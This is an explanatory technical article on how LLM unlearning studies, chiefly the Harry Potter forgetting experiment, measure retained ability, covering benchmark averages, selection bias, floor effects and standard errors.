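Eldan and Russinovich found gradient ascent unpromising for making a model forget the Harry Potter books, because penalising the model for predicting "Harry" after "My name is" mostly makes it unlearn how people introduce themselves. In a sentence about Harry's two best friends, lowering the probability of "Ron" just leaves "Hermione" as the top prediction.

So they instead had the model predict the word that a model never trained on the books would have produced. They estimated that word in two ways and combined the results.

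The first way was to replace names. GPT-4 went through passages from the books and listed expressions specific to them, with a generic substitute for each. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy" and "Quidditch" became "Skyball". The final list had about 1,500 entries, which Eldan and Russinovich call anchored terms. They ran the original model on the altered text and recorded its predictions. A model that predicts "magic" after "Harry Potter studies" will probably predict something more ordinary after "Jon studies". Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* that the method can in principle be selective, because facts attached to names that nobody replaced should stay intact.

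The second way used a copy of the model that they had trained further on the books. This copy tends to finish even neutral sentences with Harry Potter material, so a token that it favours more than the original does is probably specific to the books. The combined formula is

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{baseline}} - \alpha\,\max(0,\; v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{baseline}})$$

where each $v$ is a list of logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The baseline logits come from the original model on the altered text, the reinforced logits come from the overtrained copy on the real text, and $\alpha$ was 5. The token with the highest result became the training target.

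Eldan and Russinovich then fine-tuned the original model on the unaltered text with these targets. This took about one GPU-hour, while Meta's original training took more than 184,000. They used no retain set. The forget set contained the novels and about a million tokens of synthetic blog posts, discussions and encyclopedia-style entries about them.

### Scores and familiarity, step by step

To measure forgetting, Eldan and Russinovich had GPT-4 write 300 prompts based on passages from the books, then grade the model's completions. A completion counted fully if it contained a name or detail unique to the books, and a fifth as much if it brought in wizards or similar fantasy themes without a hint in the prompt. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which later reused the familiarity score, describes it as the total divided by the number of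 prompts. A score of 0.290 is therefore equal to 87 fully revealing completions out of 300, and 0.007 to two. GPT-4 was not a reliable grader, and Eldan and Russinovich also read the final model's completions themselves.

The table gives benchmark accuracy in per cent.

| | Start | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 | Step 100 | Step 120 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 0.290 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 | −0.283 |
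| ARC-Challenge | 44.0 | 43.1 | 42.0 | 41.7 | 41.6 | 41.6 | 41.4 | −2.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 74.4 | 74.6 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 72.8 | 72.7 | 72.4 | −2.0 |
| BoolQ | 80.7 | 80.2 | 80.1 | 79.8 | 79.8 | 79.7 | 79.6 | −1.1 |
| HellaSwag | 57.7 | 56.9 | 56.5 | 56.2 | 56.0 | 55.9 | 55.7 | −2.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 33.8 | 33.6 | 33.2 | 33.6 | 33.4 | 33.0 | 32.8 | −1.0 |
| PIQA | 76.7 | 77.5 | 77.3 | 76.3 | 76.2 | 76.1 | 76.0 | −0.7 |
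| WinoGrande | 66.3 | 67.6 | 66.9 | 66.6 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.7 | −0.6 |
| Seven-task mean | 61.9 | 61.9 | 61.4 | 61.1 | 60.9 | 60.7 | 60.5 | −1.4 |

Most of the forgetting happened before mean accuracy fell. By step 20, familiarity had dropped from 0.290 to 0.040, 88% of its total decline, while mean accuracy was still 61.9%. Scores on four benchmarks had already fallen slightly, but gains on the other three, mainly WinoGrande and PIQA, offset those losses. Over the next 100 steps, familiarity fell by only another 0.033, while mean accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

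The steps after step 20 removed associations that the familiarity score hardly registered. For the prompt "Harry Potter studies", the original model gave "magic" a probability of 22.4%. The probability was still 21.9% at step 20, then fell to 7.6% at step 80 and to zero at step 120. If Eldan and Russinovich had stopped at step 20, their model would have had a better benchmark average, but it would still have linked Harry Potter with magic.

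"Almost unaffected" reasonably describes the size of the losses. The mean score started about 24.5 points above the baseline of guessing on six tasks and always answering yes on BoolQ, and it lost about 6% of that margin. ARC-Challenge lost a larger share, about a seventh, falling 2.6 points from a start of 19 points above chance.

All seven tasks ended with lower scores, which the phrase leaves out. If unlearning had done no harm and the scores had only varied by chance, some would probably have finished higher. HellaSwag fell at every step, and the early gains on PIQA and WinoGrande had disappeared by step 120. The pattern is harder to see in the summary table near the start of the paper, whose scores match those of step 80, when WinoGrande was still 0.2 points above the original. A drop of 1.4 points could be noise, depending on the standard errors, but the decline across all seven tasks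 suggests a small, real loss.

### Two methods with equal forgetting

Eldan and Russinovich also tested each half of their method alone. With the overtrained copy but no name replacement, no setting reduced the model's familiarity with the books by much, and the model still completed basic prompts such as "Harry Potter's best friends are" with details from the books.

Name replacement without the overtrained copy did better. A search for settings that lowered familiarity to the level of the full method, while keeping benchmark scores as high as possible, found a model with equal familiarity but lower benchmark scores. "Who's Harry Potter?" reports these scores to two decimal places, so each can be off by up to half a percentage point.

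| | Original | Full method, step 120 | Name replacement alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 44.0 | 41.4 | 40 |
| ARC-Easy | 74.4 | 72.4 | 70 |
| BoolQ | 80.7 | 79.6 | 79 |
| HellaSwag | 57.7 | 55.7 | 54 |
| OpenBookQA | 33.8 | 32.8 | 33 |
| PIQA | 76.7 | 76.0 | 75 |
| WinoGrande | 66.3 | 65.7 | 61 |
| Mean | 61.9 | 60.5 | 58.9 |

Name replacement alone lowered benchmark scores by about 3.1 points, roughly twice as much as the full method. The search had made familiarity equal for the two methods, so the benchmarks were a good way to tell them apart.

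WinoGrande accounts for about 40% of the gap between the two methods, and OpenBookQA shows no difference once rounding is taken into account. Without WinoGrande, the full method's average lead shrinks from 1.6 points to about 1.1.

### Choosing a model by its benchmark scores

That search selected settings by their benchmark scores, so the winning score of 58.9 is subject to the winner's curse. Every measured score includes some luck, because a model may happen to do well on the particular questions in the test. When researchers try many settings and keep the one with the highest score, they tend to pick one that was lucky as well as good, so its score overstates how well it would do on new questions.

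Suppose ten unlearning settings all have a true average of 58.5%, and each measured average is typically off by 0.4 points. If the errors are independent, the highest score will be about 59.1% on average, even though that setting is no better than the others. Models that differ only in these settings will tend to get the same questions right, which makes the effect smaller, but trying more settings makes it larger.

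Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured the effect on public leaderboards by ranking models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescoring them on the other half. Averaged over 14 benchmarks, the top model's score was off by 2.4 points. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, studied a search more like the one for unlearning settings, in which a program tries many prompts for one model and keeps the best. They used mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder relative of MMLU. When they scored the winning prompt on the same questions used to select it, the result was between 1.0 and 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and the search program. Some of that gap arises because the reference value averages over several good prompts instead of taking the single best.

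These figures can't be applied to the Harry Potter study, which used different tests and an unknown number of settings. But selection can only have raised the score of the model trained with name replacement alone, so by itself it would make the true gap between the methods larger than 1.6 points. Eldan and Russinovich also searched for settings for the full method, however, and they don't specify what that search optimised. If benchmark scores guided it too, luck may have raised both results. A longer search for the full method would also have given it an advantage unrelated to the method itself.

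Selection also weakens the evidence because researchers use these benchmarks as a sample of everything the model should still be able to do. A search that maximises seven scores will favour settings that spare those seven tasks, even if they harm others. Researchers usually address this by choosing settings with some benchmarks and reporting results on others. Xu and colleagues split the questions of each benchmark, which corrects for luck with particular questions but not for this problem, because both halves test the same abilities.

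### Losses in neighbouring subjects

Eldan and Russinovich warned that, along with the books, the model might forget Wikipedia articles and other writing about Harry Potter. They assumed that further training on such material would easily restore that knowledge. They released the model and invited others to test it.

Lynch and colleagues tested the unlearned model on five subjects related to Harry Potter: English mythology, Dungeons and Dragons, the making of the Harry Potter films, *The Lord of the Rings* and *The Wizard of Oz*. They had ChatGPT write 45 to 50 prompts on each subject and graded the completions with the familiarity score, adapted to each subject. The unlearned model scored lower than the original Llama 2 on four subjects and the same on the other. They describe the losses on English mythology and the films as significant.

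The test used only 50 prompts, so a single revealing completion changes the score by 0.02. The score also rises when a model brings up names unprompted, so a lower score might mean that the model had become more inclined to write in general terms rather than that it had lost the facts. Either change would be a side effect, but losing the facts would be more serious.

The training procedure makes this side effect plausible. Eldan and Russinovich print a sample of the training data in which the target for "wands" is "gaze", and their list of substitutes replaces "house-elves" with "magic servants". Wands and elves also appear in plenty of other fiction. The familiarity score counted unprompted mentions of wizards as a sign that the model knew the books, so a model could improve its result by avoiding fantasy altogether.

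Qu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *The Frontier of Data Erasure*, reran the seven benchmarks on the released model and got results in line with the original ones. When they also asked it to compare magical competitions in fiction, it produced only line breaks. When they asked who wrote the Harry Potter series, it generated text denying that the series existed and crediting J.K. Rowling with the Harry Hole books, which are crime novels by Jo Nesbø. The original Llama 2 gave sensible answers to both questions. Qu and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate problems. The examples show that the model could fail badly on a question about fantasy while its benchmark scores held up, but not how often it fails.

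The seven benchmarks were unlikely to detect any of this. Six of them test school science or everyday reasoning, which don't require knowledge of fictional characters such as Gandalf. The seventh, BoolQ, comes closest to testing such knowledge. When Clark and colleagues sorted 200 of its questions by topic, 22% were about films, television and music, and 4% were about fictional events, such as whether the Incredible Hulk belongs to the Avengers. But a model that had forgotten the Avengers could still find the answer in the passage that comes with the question.

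Even without the passages, the effect on the average would have been tiny. Questions about fictional events make up 4% of BoolQ, so if the model's accuracy on them fell from 80% to 50%, the level of random guessing, the BoolQ score would drop by 1.2 points and the seven-task mean by less than 0.2. Option scoring also can't reveal an empty reply or an invented author, because the model doesn't write anything.

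Detecting such losses requires questions about the neighbouring subject itself. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) used the Harry Potter novels as the forget set and a fan-written encyclopedia about them as the knowledge to keep. They scored answers to questions about the encyclopedia by how much of the wording matched the correct answers. A simplified version of Eldan and Russinovich's method, which uses an overtrained copy but no name replacement, lowered the score from 66.9 to 63.6. A model trained on the encyclopedia but never on the novels scored 74.5, so the loss looks more than three times as large when measured against that model. The simplified version had also forgotten little, since its score on questions about the novels fell only from 59.4 to 55.7. These results therefore don't measure how much the released model lost, but the same questions could be put to that model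 directly.

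## Ranking methods by an eight-task average: Feng and colleagues, 2025

Eldan and Russinovich used benchmark scores to compare variants of one method, while Feng and colleagues compared several methods and asked whether their ranking depends on which passages the model has to forget. If some passages are harder to remove than others, a method could look harmless because it was tested on easy ones.

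Feng and colleagues measured retained utility partly by mean zero-shot accuracy on eight tasks: BoolQ, RTE, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, ARC-Challenge, ARC-Easy, OpenBookQA and PIQA. They used this average for two of their four unlearning problems, removing text from the Harry Potter novels and removing toxic replies. For those two, they also reported perplexity and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite a popular misconception. For the third problem, removing hazardous knowledge, they used MMLU. For the fourth, removing knowledge of the fictional authors in TOFU, they asked the model about other authors and about the real world.

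### NPO and GradDiff change places

Feng and colleagues first picked passages at random and used either NPO or GradDiff to unlearn them. GradDiff is their name for gradient difference, the variant of gradient ascent that also trains on the retain set. They repeated this five times, both for single passages and for groups. They stopped each run once memorisation accuracy on the passages fell below a fixed threshold, a rule adapted from Jang and colleagues.

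The model performed better with NPO for most random draws of the forget set, but better with GradDiff for some. Either method could therefore have ranked first in a study that used only one draw.

That result concerns the model's general performance. The published eight-task averages come from separate runs, which trained for five rounds instead of stopping at a threshold. The forget sets were 200 excerpts of 512 tokens each from the Harry Potter novels and 200 toxic replies. A third method, preference optimization (PO), trains the model to decline requests about the forget set. The "easy first" rows show versions that favour passages rated easier to forget.

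| Method | Harry Potter: eight-task average | Perplexity | TruthfulQA | Toxic replies: eight-task average | Perplexity | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 62.01 | 12.46 | 28.3 | 62.51 | 11.99 | 30.1 |
| PO | 61.92 | 11.88 | 29.6 | 60.28 | 12.67 | 23.9 |
| NPO | 61.22 | 12.91 | 30.2 | 62.70 | 11.95 | 30.6 |
| GradDiff, easy first | 61.91 | 12.90 | 28.4 | 62.66 | 11.71 | 30.5 |
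| PO, easy first | 61.70 | 11.76 | 29.5 | 61.54 | 12.78 | 27.7 |
| NPO, easy first | 62.05 | 12.30 | 31.1 | 63.31 | 12.82 | 32.5 |

The order of NPO and GradDiff changes here too, with GradDiff leading by 0.79 points on Harry Potter and NPO by 0.19 on toxic replies. Four more correct answers out of 277 on RTE would account for nearly all of NPO's lead. The two problems also differ in more than their passages, since the Harry Potter model was first fine-tuned on the novels.

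The other measures give different rankings. On Harry Potter, NPO has the lowest eight-task average of the three basic methods but the highest TruthfulQA score, while PO has the lowest perplexity. Neither results table includes the original model, so readers can compare the methods but can't tell how much any of them reduced accuracy. The tables also don't give separate scores for the eight tasks.

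To predict which passages will be hard to forget, Feng and colleagues make small random changes $\delta$ to the parameters $\theta$ and record how much the passage's log-probability moves:

$$\text{MRD}(x)=\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\sum_{t}\frac{P_t(\theta)-P_t(\theta+\delta)}{P_t(\theta)}\right|$$

Here $P_t$ is the log-probability of token $t$, and MRD stands for memory removal difficulty. Despite the name, a low value means the passage is hard to forget. Frequent passages had an average MRD of 0.25 and infrequent ones 0.64. Training on easier passages first raised the eight-task average in four of six comparisons, by 0.15 to 1.26 points, and lowered it slightly in the other two. This order moved NPO from last place to first on Harry Potter. On toxic replies, it raised NPO's average by 0.61 points but worsened its perplexity from 11.95 to 12.82.

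### Different papers, different tasks

Few studies average over the same eight tasks. *To Forget or Not?* (Tian, Liang and colleagues, 2024) had models forget private facts about fictional authors, such as an address, while keeping public ones, such as awards. It used five tasks, including SIQA, which asks about social situations, and RACE, a set of reading-comprehension exams. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues, 2025) removed what a model knew about particular people and used seven of Jang's nine tasks. *Forgetting-MarI* (Xu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) reported five tasks without averaging them. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) reported four accuracies alongside a combined utility score.

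| Study | Tasks | Number | Plain or normalised accuracy | Scores for each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues, 2022 | HellaSwag, LAMBADA, WinoGrande, COPA, ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, PIQA, MathQA, PubMedQA | 9 | Unmarked | Yes |
| Eldan and Russinovich, 2023 | BoolQ, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, PIQA, OpenBookQA, ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge | 7 | Unmarked | Yes |
| Tian and colleagues, 2024 | MMLU, ARC-Challenge, TruthfulQA, SIQA, RACE | 5 | Unmarked | Yes |
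| Feng and colleagues, 2025 | BoolQ, RTE, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA, PIQA | 8 | Unmarked | No |
| Yamashita and colleagues, 2025 | HellaSwag, LAMBADA, WinoGrande, COPA, ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, PubMedQA | 7 | Unmarked | As plots only |
| Xu, Ni and colleagues, 2025 | ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, PIQA, HellaSwag, MMLU | 5 | Both, except on MMLU | Yes |
| *Where, What, and How to Forget*, 2026 | MMLU, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, TruthfulQA | 4 | Unmarked | Yes |

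ARC-Challenge is the only task in all seven sets, and even its scores may not be comparable. Tian and colleagues report 70.5% on it for a fine-tuned copy of Llama-2-7B-chat. Eldan and Russinovich got 44.0% on ARC-Challenge and 74.4% on ARC-Easy with the same base model. The 70.5% may be an ARC-Easy score, or it may come from a different prompt format.

The same model's average changes with the choice of tasks. Llama-2-7B-chat averaged 61.9% on Eldan and Russinovich's seven tasks. Without OpenBookQA, its weakest task, the average is 66.6%. After unlearning, the six-task average was 65.1%, which is still higher than the original model's seven-task average. Tian's copy of the model averaged only 44.0% before unlearning, largely because it scored close to chance on two of the five tasks.

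Even within one study, the method with the highest average can be worse than another at both forgetting and retaining the intended facts. In Tian and colleagues' privacy test on Llama, a method that trains the model towards plausible wrong answers had the highest five-task average, 44.2%, slightly above the original model. Their own method, MemFlex, averaged 42.8%, but it succeeded on 83.0% of the facts to be forgotten, compared with 46.2% for the other method, and kept 81.8% of the facts to be retained, compared with 55.8%.

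Yamashita and colleagues found a similar gap when they used NPO to make Mistral-7B forget fictional people one at a time. The seven-task average was 62.4%, only 0.2 points below the original model's. They also masked the names in descriptions of other fictional people and asked the model to fill them in. On items the original model had answered correctly, the unlearned model got 38.9% right. Combining NPO with their own method raised this score to 66.7% but raised the seven-task average by only half a point.

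### What recent papers report

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* lists MMLU, TruthfulQA, HellaSwag and ARC as the common checks on general ability, and notes that studies are difficult to compare directly because there is no unified standard. In *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 180 papers. They treat general utility as separate from memory of the forget and retain sets, and warn that lucky guesses can distort multiple-choice results.

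Several papers from 2026 use MMLU as their main benchmark of general ability and also test the text the model writes. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) and *Learning What to Forget* (2026) both check for repetitive text and use a language model as a judge to compare the unlearned model's answers with the original's. The judge's scores also need checking against human ratings. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, the judge gave the unlearned models an average score of 47.3%, while human raters gave them 44.1%. The judge was harsher than the raters on one method and more lenient on another.

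MMLU can miss losses close to the forget set, just as the common-sense tasks can. In one experiment in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, a Mistral model's MMLU score rose from 65.3% to 65.9% after unlearning with GradDiff, while its score on the retain questions fell from 58.5% to 40.5%.

*Learning What to Forget* counts any MMLU score at or above the original as preserved utility, because a gain may be a harmless side effect or noise. This is reasonable when the gain is small and the original model scored well above chance. But a gain can also accompany damage. In Jang's experiments, LAMBADA scores rose while dialogue got worse.

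Other recent papers report tasks separately. *LACUNA* (2026), which tests the removal of personal details such as phone numbers, gives the change on each part of ARC. Three of its four methods never lost more than 4 points on either part, while the fourth lost 10 to 24. *Where, What, and How to Forget* gives separate scores because an overall figure can hide a failure in one area. It also compares methods at about the same level of forgetting, with each scoring 39% to 40% on questions about hazardous knowledge.

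### Scores with no room to fall

When a model is already at chance level on a benchmark, further damage can hardly lower its score, which is known as a floor effect. For example, Xu, Ni and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million parameters, on *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*, then had it forget a tenth of the sentences. After unlearning with plain gradient ascent, one of the methods they used, HellaSwag accuracy was 25%, compared with 36% for the original GPT-2 Large, and PIQA accuracy was 53%, compared with 70%. ARC-Challenge accuracy was 22% for both models. The original model was already at chance on ARC-Challenge, so the unchanged score is no evidence that any ability survived.

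Gradient ascent accounts for 13 of the 17 points lost on PIQA. Fine-tuning on the novel had already lowered accuracy by the other 4, to 66%.

Gradient ascent scored highest of the five methods on MMLU, with 25% compared with 23% for each of the others, but 25% is what guessing would give. The model's perplexity per word on Wikitext had risen from 31 to about $2\times10^{43}$, so it could no longer predict ordinary text. Under the rule in *Learning What to Forget*, its MMLU score would still count as preserved, although the test for repetitive text might well detect the problem.

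Gradient ascent did lower MMLU accuracy on a model whose starting score was high enough to drop. Xu, Ni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on a different book, after which it scored 30% on MMLU. Gradient ascent then lowered its score to 23%.

SIQA had the same problem in the study by Tian and colleagues. It has three options, and the original Llama model scored 32.9%, about what guessing would give. Models that had unlearned private facts with one of eight methods all scored between 32.6% and 33.9%. SIQA made up a fifth of the average but could not show damage from any of the methods.

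Floor effects also complicate measurements of forgetting. In the hazardous-knowledge test by Feng and colleagues, plain gradient ascent reduced accuracy on the dangerous questions to 24.7%, far below NPO's 45.9%. But MMLU accuracy was also 24.7%, so the model had lost the ability to answer almost any multiple-choice question, not just the dangerous ones.

### Correcting the average for chance

The correction $(A-q)/(1-q)$ rescales each task so that 0% is chance and 100% is a perfect score. This table applies it to the plain accuracy of two versions of GPT-2 Large, the fine-tuned model and the one produced by gradient ascent. All figures are percentages.

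| Task | Chance | Original model | After fine-tuning | After gradient ascent | Corrected, after fine-tuning | Corrected, after gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 25 | 53 | 46 | 24 | 28 | −1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 25 | 22 | 23 | 22 | −3 | −4 |
| PIQA | 50 | 70 | 66 | 53 | 32 | 6 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 36 | 36 | 25 | 15 | 0 |
| MMLU | 25 | 23 | 23 | 25 | −3 | 0 |
| Mean | | 40.8 | 38.8 | 29.8 | 13.9 | 0.1 |

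The ordinary mean fell from 38.8% to 29.8%, a loss of less than a quarter, but the corrected mean fell from 13.9% to 0.1%, so the model lost almost all its ability on these tasks.

The choice of tasks also determines how large the loss looks. The ordinary mean fell by 15.3 points on ARC-Easy, PIQA and HellaSwag alone, but rose by half a point on ARC-Challenge and MMLU. Comparing drops instead of averages therefore doesn't make studies with different tasks comparable.

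The correction matters for stronger models too. On the six main benchmarks, where the floor is about 39.5%, a fall from 67% to 64% is less than a twentieth of the original score but about a ninth of its margin above the floor.

The range can be much smaller on a single benchmark. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) tests an extra training step that makes forgotten material harder to relearn. The smallest model, with one billion parameters, started at 48.0% on MMLU, only 23 points above chance. With GradDiff, the extra step lowered accuracy by 8.9 points, nearly two fifths of the range. With three of the fourteen methods, accuracy fell to between 25.6% and 28.7%, close to chance.

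Correcting for chance magnifies random variation, because it turns a one-point change into 1.3 points on HellaSwag, 2 on PIQA and 2.6 on BoolQ. In an eight-task average like Feng's, this would be a particular problem for RTE, which has so few questions and whose changes would double.

The correction also doesn't help when accuracy on a task fails to reflect the damage for some other reason. Xu, Ni and colleagues had GPT-2 Large forget sentences about Hermione, Snape and Ron in turn, using gradient ascent with a penalty for changing its predictions on the retain set. The last step lowered ARC-Easy accuracy from 46.2% to 44.6%, still well above chance, while perplexity on Wikitext rose to 34 billion from 50. A limited number of words with almost zero probability can push perplexity that high, so the figure may exaggerate how widespread the damage was. Still, the 1.6-point drop in accuracy doesn't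 reveal such a drastic change.

### Scores near the top

The opposite problem is a ceiling effect, in which models answer nearly every question correctly, so their scores can't rise much further and differences between them become hard to see. This seems less serious for unlearning, because the concern is that scores will fall, and high scores have plenty of room to do so.

But a test that is too easy can also hide damage. Suppose the correct option leads the next one by 8 in log-probability, which makes it about 3,000 times as probable. If unlearning cuts that lead to 2, the correct option is only about seven times as probable, but the model still picks it. A model could therefore keep a high score on a benchmark full of such questions even if the correct options' leads became much smaller.

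Most of the models in these unlearning studies score well below the ceiling. People score about 94% to 96% on WinoGrande, PIQA and HellaSwag, while Llama-2-7B-chat scored 66.3%, 76.7% and 57.7% before unlearning. The newer Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B models that Yamashita and colleagues used averaged 62.2% and 57.6% on their seven tasks before unlearning. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, the 3B and 8B Llama 3 models started at 61.6% and 67.0% on MMLU. Larger open-weight models are probably closer to the ceiling, particularly on the easier common-sense tasks, so stable scores would be weaker evidence that they kept their abilities than for the small models in most of these experiments.

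## Small differences: standard errors and changed answers

Many of the differences in these studies are a point or less, and a new set of test questions might reverse them. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, reported most of their differences in units of the standard error, the typical size of the error that comes from testing on a finite number of questions. They added a loss to SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO. The loss pushes the activations for forget-set text away from those for retain-set text. They used SimNPO with and without this loss to make Llama-3.2-3B forget fictional authors from TOFU, then tested both models with the Harness.

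| Score | SimNPO | SimNPO with added loss | Difference | Size in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.0 | 59.3 | +0.3 | 0.59 |
| GSM8K | 64.4 | 65.4 | +1.0 | 0.53 |
| HumanEval | 45.1 | 41.5 | −3.7 | 0.67 |
| MBPP | 44.8 | 44.2 | −0.6 | 0.19 |
| TruthfulQA | 43.9 | 44.9 | +1.0 | 0.44 |
| ARC-Challenge, plain | 43.3 | 44.8 | +1.5 | 0.71 |
| ARC-Challenge, normalised | 44.2 | 46.5 | +2.3 | 1.12 |
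| HellaSwag, plain | 53.6 | 54.2 | +0.6 | 0.89 |
| HellaSwag, normalised | 71.4 | 71.8 | +0.4 | 0.61 |
| IFEval, whole prompt, strict | 48.2 | 48.6 | +0.4 | 0.12 |
| IFEval, whole prompt, loose | 57.5 | 55.5 | −2.0 | 0.67 |
| IFEval, per instruction, strict | 62.8 | 62.4 | −0.5 | not given |
| IFEval, per instruction, loose | 69.1 | 68.0 | −1.1 | not given |

Eight of the 13 scores rose, and none fell by more than 3.7 points. Eleven of the differences have a standard error, and all eleven are smaller than 1.2 standard errors. Tang and Khanna conclude that the added loss preserved the model's abilities. They don't count the eight rises as an improvement, which is sensible, especially since the 13 scores come from only eight benchmarks.

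Four of those benchmarks require the model to write. GSM8K has school mathematics problems, HumanEval and MBPP have programming tasks, and IFEval checks whether a reply follows instructions such as a word limit. The stable scores on these four are fair evidence that the added loss did not make the model repetitive on other subjects, as it did on questions about the forgotten authors. In its replies to those questions, the most frequent sequence of four words or tokens made up 47% of all such sequences, compared with 6% without the loss.

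### The missing original

This table leaves out the original model, as do the results tables of Feng and colleagues. It shows that the added loss did little further harm, but not how much harm SimNPO had already done.

Another of their experiments does include the original model. In it, Tang and Khanna tried to remove knowledge useful for cyberattacks from Zephyr-7B, an open chat model. Zephyr scored 58.1% on MMLU before unlearning, a figure they took from the published results for RMU. It scored 52.6% after SimNPO and 52.2% after SimNPO with the added loss. The two unlearned models differ by 0.4 points, less than one standard error, but both score more than 5 points, or about nine standard errors, below the original. Little of that drop can come from losing the targeted knowledge, because MMLU has only 100 questions on computer security, and getting them all wrong would lower the score by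 about 0.7 points.

### The standard error of one score

A benchmark is a sample of the questions its designers could have asked. Suppose a model would answer a share $p$ of all such questions correctly. Its score on a single question is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, which has a variance of $p(1-p)$. Averaging over $n$ independent questions divides the variance by $n$, and the standard error is the square root:

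$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The formula gives a standard error of about 1.4 points for ARC-Challenge, with 1,172 questions and an accuracy of 44%, and about 0.5 points for HellaSwag, with 10,042 questions. The table applies the formula to the scores of Llama-2-7B-chat before it unlearned the Harry Potter novels.

| Benchmark | Questions | Accuracy | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
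| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 57.7 | 0.5 |
| BoolQ | 3,270 | 80.7 | 0.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 74.4 | 0.9 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 76.7 | 1.0 |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 66.3 | 1.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 44.0 | 1.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 33.8 | 2.1 |

A measured score lies within one standard error of the true value about two thirds of the time, and within two standard errors about 95% of the time.

The difference between two scores has a larger error than either score alone. If the errors are independent, their variances add:

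$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2+\text{SE}_2^2}$$

When two scores are similar, the standard error of their difference is about 1.4 times the standard error of either score. For ARC-Challenge it is 2.05 points, so Tang and Khanna's plain-score difference of 1.45 points is 0.71 standard errors, as they report. Their other ratios also fit this formula. The two models answered the same questions, but the formula treats them as if they had answered different ones, so it overstates the error.

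These standard errors account only for chance in which questions are in the test. The scores also vary with the choice of passages to forget, as Feng and colleagues found, and with the randomness of training. Tang and Khanna repeated the unlearning with three random seeds for some of their other measures, but the 13 scores come from a single run.

### The standard error of an average

The benchmarks have separate questions, so their errors are independent and the variances add. Dividing the sum of $K$ scores by $K$ divides the standard error by $K$ as well:

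$$\text{SE}(\bar{A})=\frac{1}{K}\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{SE}_k^2}$$

The squared standard errors in the table for the six main benchmarks add up to about 6.35, so the standard error of their average is √6.35 / 6, or about 0.42 points. An unpaired difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.6 points.

The 1.4-point drop over seven tasks in the Harry Potter study is about twice the unpaired standard error of the difference, which is 0.67 points. Chance alone would produce a difference that large only about one time in 25.

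Adding a benchmark can make an average less precise. Adding OpenBookQA raises the standard error from 0.42 to 0.47 points. Adding RTE as well, at an accuracy of around 65%, raises it to about 0.55. These two benchmarks have less than 4% of the questions in the eight-task set but account for about two thirds of the variance. The unpaired standard error of a difference between the eight-task averages that Feng and colleagues compared is about 0.8 points. GradDiff's lead of 0.79 points on Harry Potter is about one standard error, and NPO's lead of 0.19 points on toxic replies is about a quarter of a standard error.

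### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time, which takes about two standard errors. A difference can miss this threshold because it is small or because the test is too short to measure it, so missing it doesn't show that there is no difference.

The SimNPO model solved 74 of HumanEval's 164 problems, and the version with the added loss solved 68. This drop of 3.7 percentage points has an unpaired standard error of 5.5 points, so the 90% confidence interval (±1.645 standard errors) runs from a drop of 12.7 points to a gain of 5.3. The result is consistent with no change, but also with the model losing more than a quarter of its programming ability. With only 20 problems, even a much larger drop would not have been statistically significant.

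A researcher who claims that two models perform equally well has to state the largest difference that would still count as equal and show that the real difference is smaller.

### The same accuracy with different answers

A model's accuracy can stay exactly the same even when its answers change, because it can get some questions newly wrong and equally many newly right. The best measurements of this come from work on compression, which reduces the memory or computation a model needs, usually by storing its parameters with fewer bits (quantization). A compressed model should behave just like the original, as an unlearned model should outside the forget set.

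In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compressed Llama 2 and Yi chat models and counted flips, the questions whose answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They report accuracy changes of 0 to 2% across six quantization schemes and seven tasks, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. The 13.6% comes from Llama-2-7B-chat on MMLU, where accuracy fell by slightly more than 2 points, from 47.2% to 44.8%.

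Their results for a 4-bit version of the same model cover the five tasks that unlearning papers use most often. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and the number of questions in each benchmark.

| Task | Accuracy before | Change in points | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Share flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 77.2 | 0.0 | 56 | 56 | 6.1% |
| HellaSwag | 75.5 | −1.1 | 286 | 179 | 4.6% |
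| ARC-Easy | 69.7 | −1.1 | 104 | 77 | 7.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 44.3 | +0.7 | 50 | 58 | 9.2% |
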